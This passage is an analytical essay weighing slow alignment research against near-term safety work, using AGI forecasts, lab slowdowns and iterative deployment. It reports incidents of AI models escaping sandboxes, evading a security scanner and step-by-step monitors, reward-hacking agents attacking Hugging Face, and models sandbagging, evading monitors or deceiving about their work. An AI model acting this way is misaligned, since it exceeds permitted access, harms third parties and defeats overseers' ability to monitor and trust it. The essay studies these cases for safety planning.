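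If this is right, AGI in 2028 would make it less likely that superintelligence takes until 2040. Laboratories have the most reason to end the split if AGI comes soon, but they would then also have the least time after AGI. In the 2027 case, Forethought expects only limited time to use AGI labour under human control before superintelligence arrives. An argument that relies on both short AGI timelines and a slow decade afterwards therefore combines two assumptions that don't fit together very well.

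Manheim can reply that he claimed only that a long gap was possible. A fast takeoff is more likely on short timelines but isn't certain, and governments might enforce a gap that technology alone would not provide. His other claim doesn't depend on a long gap. If methods that align AGI fail on superintelligence, they fail whether it arrives twelve years or twelve months after AGI. With only twelve months, people would have to do more of the work beforehand or give it to AGI systems, and Manheim's argument would then depend on Nesov's. Forethought also notes that people can't put off all long-timeline work without loss. It was not writing about agent foundations in particular, but the point applies to any theory that takes years of thought.

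The resources that long-horizon research uses also matter, but less than Charbel-Raphaël's objection might suggest. Mathematical research needs little computing power, and a testing team may gain very little from adding a good mathematician.

Manheim's argument gives the best reason, among those for slow research, to treat research on superintelligence as a distinct subject. Researchers in this area ask which methods would still work once people can no longer check the results, and they can't answer that by showing that a method works on the next product. But the subject doesn't need its own team. Physicists who study different problems often share a department, and the same researcher could work on both a chatbot's faults and theory. To justify a separate team, Manheim would have to show that people do the theory worse when they share managers and deadlines with a product, and his argument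 doesn't address this.

### When quick methods look hopeless

*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* makes a bleaker argument. It applies to researchers who believe that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe soon and that nothing anyone can do in the near term would make this less likely. They should work on long projects, even ones that the catastrophe will probably cut short. On their assumptions, short projects achieve nothing, while a long one might achieve something if there is more time than expected. The post extends this reasoning to recruiting researchers and building the field as well as to foundational work.

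The logic is valid, but the conclusion can change if near-term work has even a little value. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI comes too soon for the long project and a 5% chance that it leaves enough time. If near-term work is worth nothing, the long project is the better choice. But if near-term work does some good when AI comes soon, and none otherwise, the two choices are equal when that good is one-nineteenth of what the long project would do if it had time (0.95 × 1/19 = 0.05). Near-term work is better if it does more good than that. A researcher this sure of short timelines therefore has to be almost certain that near-term work is useless to justify choosing the long project.

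Few people are that certain. The post's author added a note saying they did not hold the view. A reader replied that nobody could justify confidence in it, because researchers had hardly begun to try near-term approaches and had not shown that they fail. Researchers have since tried more of them, with some success on measurable faults. Anthropic reduced reward hacking in Claude 3.7, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports work on ten known failures. The paper cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research.

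Fixing measurable faults may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, which a determined pessimist could argue would come from faults that nobody can measure. But it would take a further argument to show that this work has no value. Even *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* doesn't claim that. It calls the field's main plan, which is to stretch methods like RLHF and then rely on smarter AI for help, embarrassing, but it concedes that the plan might work and considers experiment more promising than most "blue-sky theory work". So someone can despair of the current plan without wanting to replace it with theory.

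The premise that nothing can reduce the near-term risk applies to new laws and a pause in development as well as technical work. Haiku, who told Nesov that short timelines very likely mean "we're just dead", nevertheless thought that governance could prevent the disaster and was much more tractable than technical alignment. A pessimist of that kind should move from alignment research to politics, and has no particular reason to take up decision theory.

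Some researchers choose long projects for similar reasons. *Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world* explains one researcher's decision to work on the case in which alignment is hard and there is a long time to solve it. The reasons included personal fit and a belief that an AI's capabilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Fit is a respectable reason for an individual's career choice, but a laboratory deciding how to divide a budget would need to know much more.

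Without its extreme premise, the argument supports only keeping some long projects, which its author also recommends. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, reached a similar position in a 2026 interview with Wiblin. He agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready, but he rejected blanket advice to do only that work. This is a reason for someone to continue long-horizon research, but it leaves open whether a laboratory should do it.

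### Slow research outside the laboratories

A company can accept that the world needs long-horizon research and still decline to employ the people who do it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has paid for a large programme of this kind. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to ensure that powerful AI systems behave as intended. By August 2025, ARIA was putting £59 million into the effort. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) reported that 50 software engineers and specialists in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, were meeting in Bristol to work on it. They wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with numerical safety guarantees like those expected of nuclear power stations and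 passenger aircraft.

A public agency doesn't have to launch chatbots, so its researchers avoid one of the pressures that might reduce slow work inside a company. Their work can still be reorganised, as it was in August 2026, when ARIA changed its research portfolio and moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. They may also face the problem that Teixeira raised, because a proof about a powerful AI system is of little use unless the system's developer adopts it.

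## How much time the forecasts leave for slow research

A three-year research project that starts in December 2026 ends in December 2029. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company by then, while others don't expect AGI until the middle of the century. They disagree about the speed of progress, but much of the gap comes from their forecasting different events.

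### What the forecasters expect

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder". AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

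Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. They had thought this doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimates four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. So his date moved partly because models had improved quickly and partly because he lowered his estimate of how good they had to be.

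In August AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and a better way of estimating them. Its preferred method now starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20, and estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder at about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027.

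Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. He lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

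When a reader asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were two years apart, Lifland pointed to some differences in their inputs to the model, but guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland feels it will take longer.

An automated coder may still be bad at other things. The group also forecasts AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, then about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, to roughly mid-2033. The shift during 2025 alone was longer than a three-year research project.

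In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must, among other things, assemble a complicated model car and pass a long, adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. An automated coder needs no robotic skill, so the later date doesn't show that Metaculus users are more sceptical about software.

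*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a much later median of 2050 among its experts. The forecast used a demanding standard: AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

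Heads of laboratories tend to give earlier dates. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. Fortune added that he had predicted the arrival of certain capabilities largely accurately, but not always their effects.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't think there is a date to forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and that the last takes decades. They would rather invest in society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse than plan for the control of a superintelligence.

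If they are right, slow research has plenty of time, but the problem that a theory of superintelligence addresses may never arise in the expected form. Their argument is strongest for harms that depend on wide adoption. It is weaker for a laboratory that uses a dangerous model for its own research, since the model could cause harm before hospitals and banks adopt it.

The newest evidence mostly favours the early dates. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still controlled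 the work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the findings had shortened many people's timelines. He thought a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away, but said the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. Outsiders can't judge this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecasts from April and August are older than this report, so some of their dates may now be too late.

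### A worked example

A rough calculation can turn these dates into a comparison between projects. It is the author's own, and none of the forecasters made it.

Suppose that a milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. If the median date is *m* years away, the chance that the milestone is still to come halves every *m* years. A project with a lead time of *L* years then finishes first with probability

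S = 2^(−L/m)

The middle of 2028 is about 1.6 years from December 2026. A three-year project lasts 1.9 times as long, so *S* is 2^(−1.9), or about 27%.

If AI arrives before the research is finished, hand-off may still save a share *h* of the project's value. The project's expected value is then B × (S + (1 − S)h), where *B* is the benefit of the finished research. If a project to improve the next model is worth *V* no matter when AI arrives, the slow project is the better choice when *B* is more than V/(S + (1 − S)h).

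| Milestone | Median | Chance that a three-year project finishes first | Factor if h = 0.1 | Factor if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028 | 27% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | mid-2030 | 56% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AGI, if before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 92% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

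The rows are not four opinions about one event, so averaging them would make no sense.

Even if the earliest forecast date is right, a three-year project needs to offer only about three times the benefit of the quick one. People who do foundational research usually believe that success would be worth far more than one improvement to one model, so this requirement is less of an obstacle than talk of "no time left" suggests. But *B* has to account for the chance that the research leads nowhere. If only one such project in ten works, a success has to be worth about 29 times as much as the quick project.

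Longer projects do much worse. With a lead time of ten years and *h* at 0.1, the four factors are about 9.0, 4.3, 2.7 and 1.3. The factor can never exceed 1/*h*, so someone who thinks that hand-off saves a tenth of the value should never discount slow research more than tenfold. Charbel-Raphaël guessed the same tenfold discount in reply to Nesov. If the automated coder is the relevant deadline and arrives in 2028, the discount for ten-year theory depends almost entirely on *h*, while the discount for a three-year project also depends on the date.

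A constant yearly chance is convenient but unrealistic. In the first row it implies a 35% chance of an automated coder by December 2027, which may be more than someone with a median of mid-2028 believes. It also leaves too little probability for late dates. Halstead's figures give a project that ends in January 2030 a 40% chance of finishing first and one that ends in January 2035 a 20% chance. A constant yearly chance that matched the first figure would make the second only 9%. Forecasts often have long tails like this, which help very slow projects most.

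It is harder to decide which milestone sets the deadline, because that depends on the research. Research on monitoring AI programmers has to be ready when companies start relying on them, so its deadline is roughly the arrival of the automated coder. Work on a theory of how to align superintelligence may have longer. Under Lifland's forecasts, a three-year project has a 56% chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives and a 73% chance of finishing before expert-level AI, which he forecasts for mid-2033. Both figures assume the same pace of AI progress, so the difference comes from the choice of milestone.

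The calculation also assumes that a project benefits people only once it ends, though many projects yield something useful earlier. Treating the median as a deadline is a worse mistake. Someone who drops good work because it would mature in 2029, a year after the median, ignores the later half of the forecast and may lose months looking for a faster project that turns out to be less useful.

### When an effort does the most good

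The next-model project is probably not worth the same in every case, as the calculation assumes it is. If AI arrives very soon, a better monitor for the next model may be one of the few protections in place, but if AI arrives late, engineers will have replaced that monitor many times. Suppose the project is worth twice as much when AI arrives within three years as when it arrives later. The factor for the first row, measured against the project's value in the late case, then rises from 2.9 to about 5. If the project is instead worth half as much when AI arrives early, perhaps because nobody has time to install the monitor properly, the factor falls to 1.9.

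In its January 2026 note, Forethought estimated leverage for each of its three dates for fully automated AI research. Leverage means how much good an effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future it saves is better, and that the quality of that future also depends on the date. This is a response to the common assumption that the earliest date has the highest leverage because fewer people are preparing for it and the danger is greater.

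Forethought values work against takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of a future without a takeover. Mia and Will estimated that value separately by judging how likely humanity would be to reach something near the best possible future. They considered dangers such as a handful of people seizing power, wars, pandemics, and leaders with bad values.

| Full automation of AI research | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
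|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| End of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| End of 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Will was far gloomier than Mia, but both rated 2035 highest. They thought that early automation would make an extreme concentration of power more likely, and that late automation would give authoritarian governments such as China's more influence.

On these figures, the 2035 future is worth roughly 30% to 50% more than the 2027 one. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately could do that. If time is short, few others have the skills to take their place.

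Forethought gives funders different advice. It thinks those working against takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035. Nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, because new organisations need time to form and new researchers need training. A later date allows funding to grow, and a slower transition might give funders time to hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can still control. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates like 2045, when a world without a takeover is more likely.

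The numbers aren't very reliable. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 future first. The difference between researchers and funders seems more reliable, because it depends on how long it takes to train people and build organisations and doesn't require an estimate of the value of the whole future.

Forethought would advise a laboratory's current safety staff, who are experienced, to focus on early AGI dates. The laboratory also has a lot of money, some of which could fund work that matures in the 2030s. But the advice to individuals assumes that they can do something useful immediately. A decision theorist who can't could reasonably continue with theory, however much leverage safety work would have if AGI arrived in 2027.

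In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considered which kinds of work to do early and which to do later. He saw one reason to wait in what he called nearsightedness, which means that people see a distant problem poorly, so much of their early work on it may turn out to be irrelevant. He also argued that some work benefits from an early start, because a field's direction is easier to change before it has settled, people who improve their own skills benefit for longer, and recruiting others starts a process of growth. He therefore favoured steering the field, building skills and recruiting at first, and working directly on the risk later.

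In 2014, Ord's concern that early efforts are nearsighted was a reason to postpone much technical work on AI. If AGI is two or three years away, the same reasoning favours direct work now, since researchers can examine models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. Slow theory could still count as setting a direction if AIs that do research will soon follow agendas written by people, as Nesov expects. Ord's scheme doesn't settle whether a particular theory will set a direction or prove nearsighted.

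In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (October 2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled funders who can keep their capital invested or spend it on research and influence that accumulate over time. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were probably spending no more than 3% at the time. The paper came out the month before ChatGPT, and most forecasts now predict AGI sooner than they did then.

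A funder can follow both this advice and Forethought's, because Cook and Corlouer address how fast to spend and Forethought addresses which future to prepare for. Someone who pays today for research that will be ready in 2035 is spending early to prepare for a later date. On these arguments, slow research suits a foundation or a public agency such as ARIA better than it suits a laboratory's most experienced engineers.

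### Laboratories choose part of the timeline

Researchers forecast when AGI will arrive, but the companies that give short timelines as a reason for hurrying can affect the date, because they are also building the systems. AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A company that treats those dates as fixed deadlines is therefore assuming that nobody, including itself, will slow down.

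*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI later wrote that this had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

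The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" and they used it for alignment.

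A slowdown of a year or two is short for a technology, but it would make a three-year project much more likely to finish first. If every arrival date in the first row of the worked example moved back by one year, the project's chance of finishing first would rise from 27% to 42%. A two-year delay would raise it to 65%, which is higher than the chance under Lifland's later median with no slowdown.

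Amodei, by contrast, wanted extra time mainly because current systems had become worth studying. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them with learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers present models an enormous source of insight into what goes wrong. His reasoning supports joining the two kinds of safety work, though a theorist could agree that extra time is needed and disagree about how to use it.

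Anthropic's own progress looked fast that autumn. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that Amodei published his appeal while METR was still investigating how much the company had sped up. In response to METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own and promised further safety measures.

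Some of these measures came on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued.

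The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave estimates of how far such steps would delay the full automation of AI research:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | about 2 months |
| Waiting 14 days, throughout the period of fastest progress | about 2 weeks |
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |

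He thought the last figure was slightly too low, and all the figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues during it. If the longest of these delays, two months, pushed the automated coder back by the same amount, a three-year project's chance in the first row would rise from 27% to 29%. Anthropic's announced delays therefore make almost no room for slow research. Moving more than a hundred people to safety and security could matter much more, but it doesn't add time, and most of them seem to be going to work on the next models.

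Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) questions whether outsiders can verify even the six weeks, since only Anthropic knew the original date. The article accepts that there was probably some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also objects that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic decides what counts as such work.

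Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The choice between their plans matters more to slow research than most disagreements among forecasters do. Lifland's plan would leave time for ten-year projects, while Amodei's would mainly help projects that are nearly finished.

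Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in AI capability. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models. Under a strict rule, the next level of AI would have to wait for the research behind its safeguards, so slow research could delay AI but could not arrive too late for it. The rule would work only if every leading developer followed it and nobody lowered the standard when the research took longer than expected.

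No laboratory can arrange an industry-wide slowdown alone. Alberto Romero (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that Amodei's September appeal won support from the heads of rival companies but not from the governments that mattered most. President Trump refused to slow down, and China dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic. A company that delays its own model while its rivals carry on gains time to make that model safe, but it may not change when the first dangerous system appears.

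A laboratory controls when it starts training its next model, when it lets that model do AI research, and how many people it assigns to safety. If its leaders say there is no time for a three-year project because AGI is two years away, they are partly describing their own plan, which they could change.

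## Whether the next model is the one that matters

Even if AGI is only a year or two away, the next model a laboratory releases probably won't be AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and six more models over the next thirteen months: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and, on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. That is about one every two months, not counting GPT-5.1, a smaller update. At the same pace, OpenAI would release roughly nine more models between December 2026 and mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder. Given that median and a constant monthly chance of arrival, the probability that an automated coder arrives in the next two months is only about 7%.

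Nine releases need not mean nine new base models, because developers can pretrain one base model and build several releases on it by training it further in different ways. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to turn the same base model into later versions of GPT-6 with more reinforcement learning. The pace of releases may also be falling. In November OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow down releases. At one release every four months, fewer than five would fit before mid-2028.

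The count also leaves out models that a company uses without releasing them, and the first automated coder could be one of those.

A laboratory that puts all its safety effort into the next release is therefore probably preparing for a model that is not AGI. This could still be sensible if what it learns also applies to later models.

### OpenAI's argument from continuity

In early 2025 OpenAI explained why it expected lessons from current systems to carry over to later ones. It had previously thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were so, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from the ones before it. They could only practice by treating weak systems more cautiously than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use.

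Its newer view leads to a different policy:

1. AI systems become more useful step by step, and the first AGI is one step among many.
2. Each system is similar enough to the next for experience with one to help make the other safe.
3. Developers learn a great deal about faults and misuse by watching people use a system in the real world.
4. So they should release systems in stages, study what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next one.

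OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and concluded that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It thought safety researchers disagreed about the release of ChatGPT because some expected a sudden jump to AGI and saw the release as a setback for safety, while others expected gradual progress and saw a chance to learn.

This is a convenient conclusion for a company that earns its money by releasing models. Continuity is a good reason to study present systems but a weaker reason to release each one, since developers can study a model without selling it. OpenAI allowed for this, saying that it might test riskier models only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed and keep the AI itself private.

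The argument depends most on its second step, which Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety also assumes in some form. OpenAI itself cautioned that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, objected that OpenAI had not made clear what "continuous" meant. It also said that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence rested on unproven assumptions, and that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

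The complaint about the word "continuous" is fair, because small steps can still come very quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported OpenAI's concern that self-improving AI without enough safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise. Systems would still arrive one after another, but nobody would have time to learn from each one before the next.

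A smooth curve can also hide a jump in capabilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants the industry to set capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changes.

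In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects important changes between models that make existing precautions stop working or leave them aimed at the wrong threat. This can happen without any sudden change in the model itself, because a small gain in capability can be enough to defeat a precaution that worked on the previous model. He also argues that because AI is improving exponentially, a developer who waits for visible harm before responding will always respond too late.

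### Future problems in present models

In 2023, Leike's team expected to need stand-ins for future misaligned models, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had real cases of misalignment to study.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen the model's method and later used it in their own record-setting entries.

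On another occasion, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security scanner that had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked actions one at a time, though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

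This is a very good example for the continuity argument. Staff saw a new kind of failure in a real model, understood it and made the next version safer. It helped that the failure was easy to see, since the model told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. But OpenAI assessed its own repairs, and on only a few cases. It published the account on 20 July, the same day it found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

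OpenAI and METR both published reports on that attack in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An interest in the scorer suggests reward hacking, which Anthropic had already found in Claude 3.7's programming work. Researchers could have learned about that tendency from much weaker models, as the continuity argument predicts. Its effects once hundreds of agents worked together would have been harder to predict, and another company suffered the damage.

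OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to test whether its improved monitors would have caught the attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, although a monitor is easier to build when engineers already know the attack it must detect.

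### Failures that nobody can see

Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it. The worst failures of future systems may appear only when people can no longer check a model's work, in which case a long record of visible failures in earlier models would give little warning of them.

The newest models have moved some way in that direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for people or other systems to follow what it is doing and why. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past them when asked to carry out sabotage.

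These findings come mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it does this unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thought it might be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

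However, a model that reveals less may also get fewer flags, so a fall in recorded faults is weaker evidence of improvement when monitorability is lower. Suppose that three successive models each commit 100 serious faults, and that reviewers catch 95 in the oldest, 80 in the next and 40 in the newest. The records would show steady improvement even though there had been none. Nothing suggests that Astra's results are this misleading, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests.

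A change in model design could speed up the loss of readable reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

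OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also argue, as InfoCom reported, that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Studying earlier models for faults might not reveal this danger, because there would be no relevant fault to find. This is one of the better reasons to continue research on superintelligence alongside work on the next release.

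Even visible improvements may not last from one version to the next. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests came less than a month after GPT-6 Astra's release. They also show that ordinary checks before release still catch measurable faults.

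### Problems that arrive before release

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because the model's faults would have affected mainly its users. Withholding a model from release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during an evaluation. It also would not have contained the long-running model, which got out of its sandbox while only OpenAI's staff had access to it.

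In another incident during training, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet. Business Today reported that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company had already improved its monitoring because of the Hugging Face incident, which probably explains why staff noticed this one much sooner.

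OpenAI had partly anticipated the danger in its rules. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI did not determine that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity until 7 August, more than three weeks after the attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covers models the company has released and includes internal ones only in some cases.

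OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored the internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or use of a model with tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

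By November, OpenAI was dividing its work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, developers know least about whether the model is aligned, so the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, which IT之家 reported can give it wider access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. A misaligned model could do a lot of damage with that access months before a customer saw it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

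### Safety cases for training

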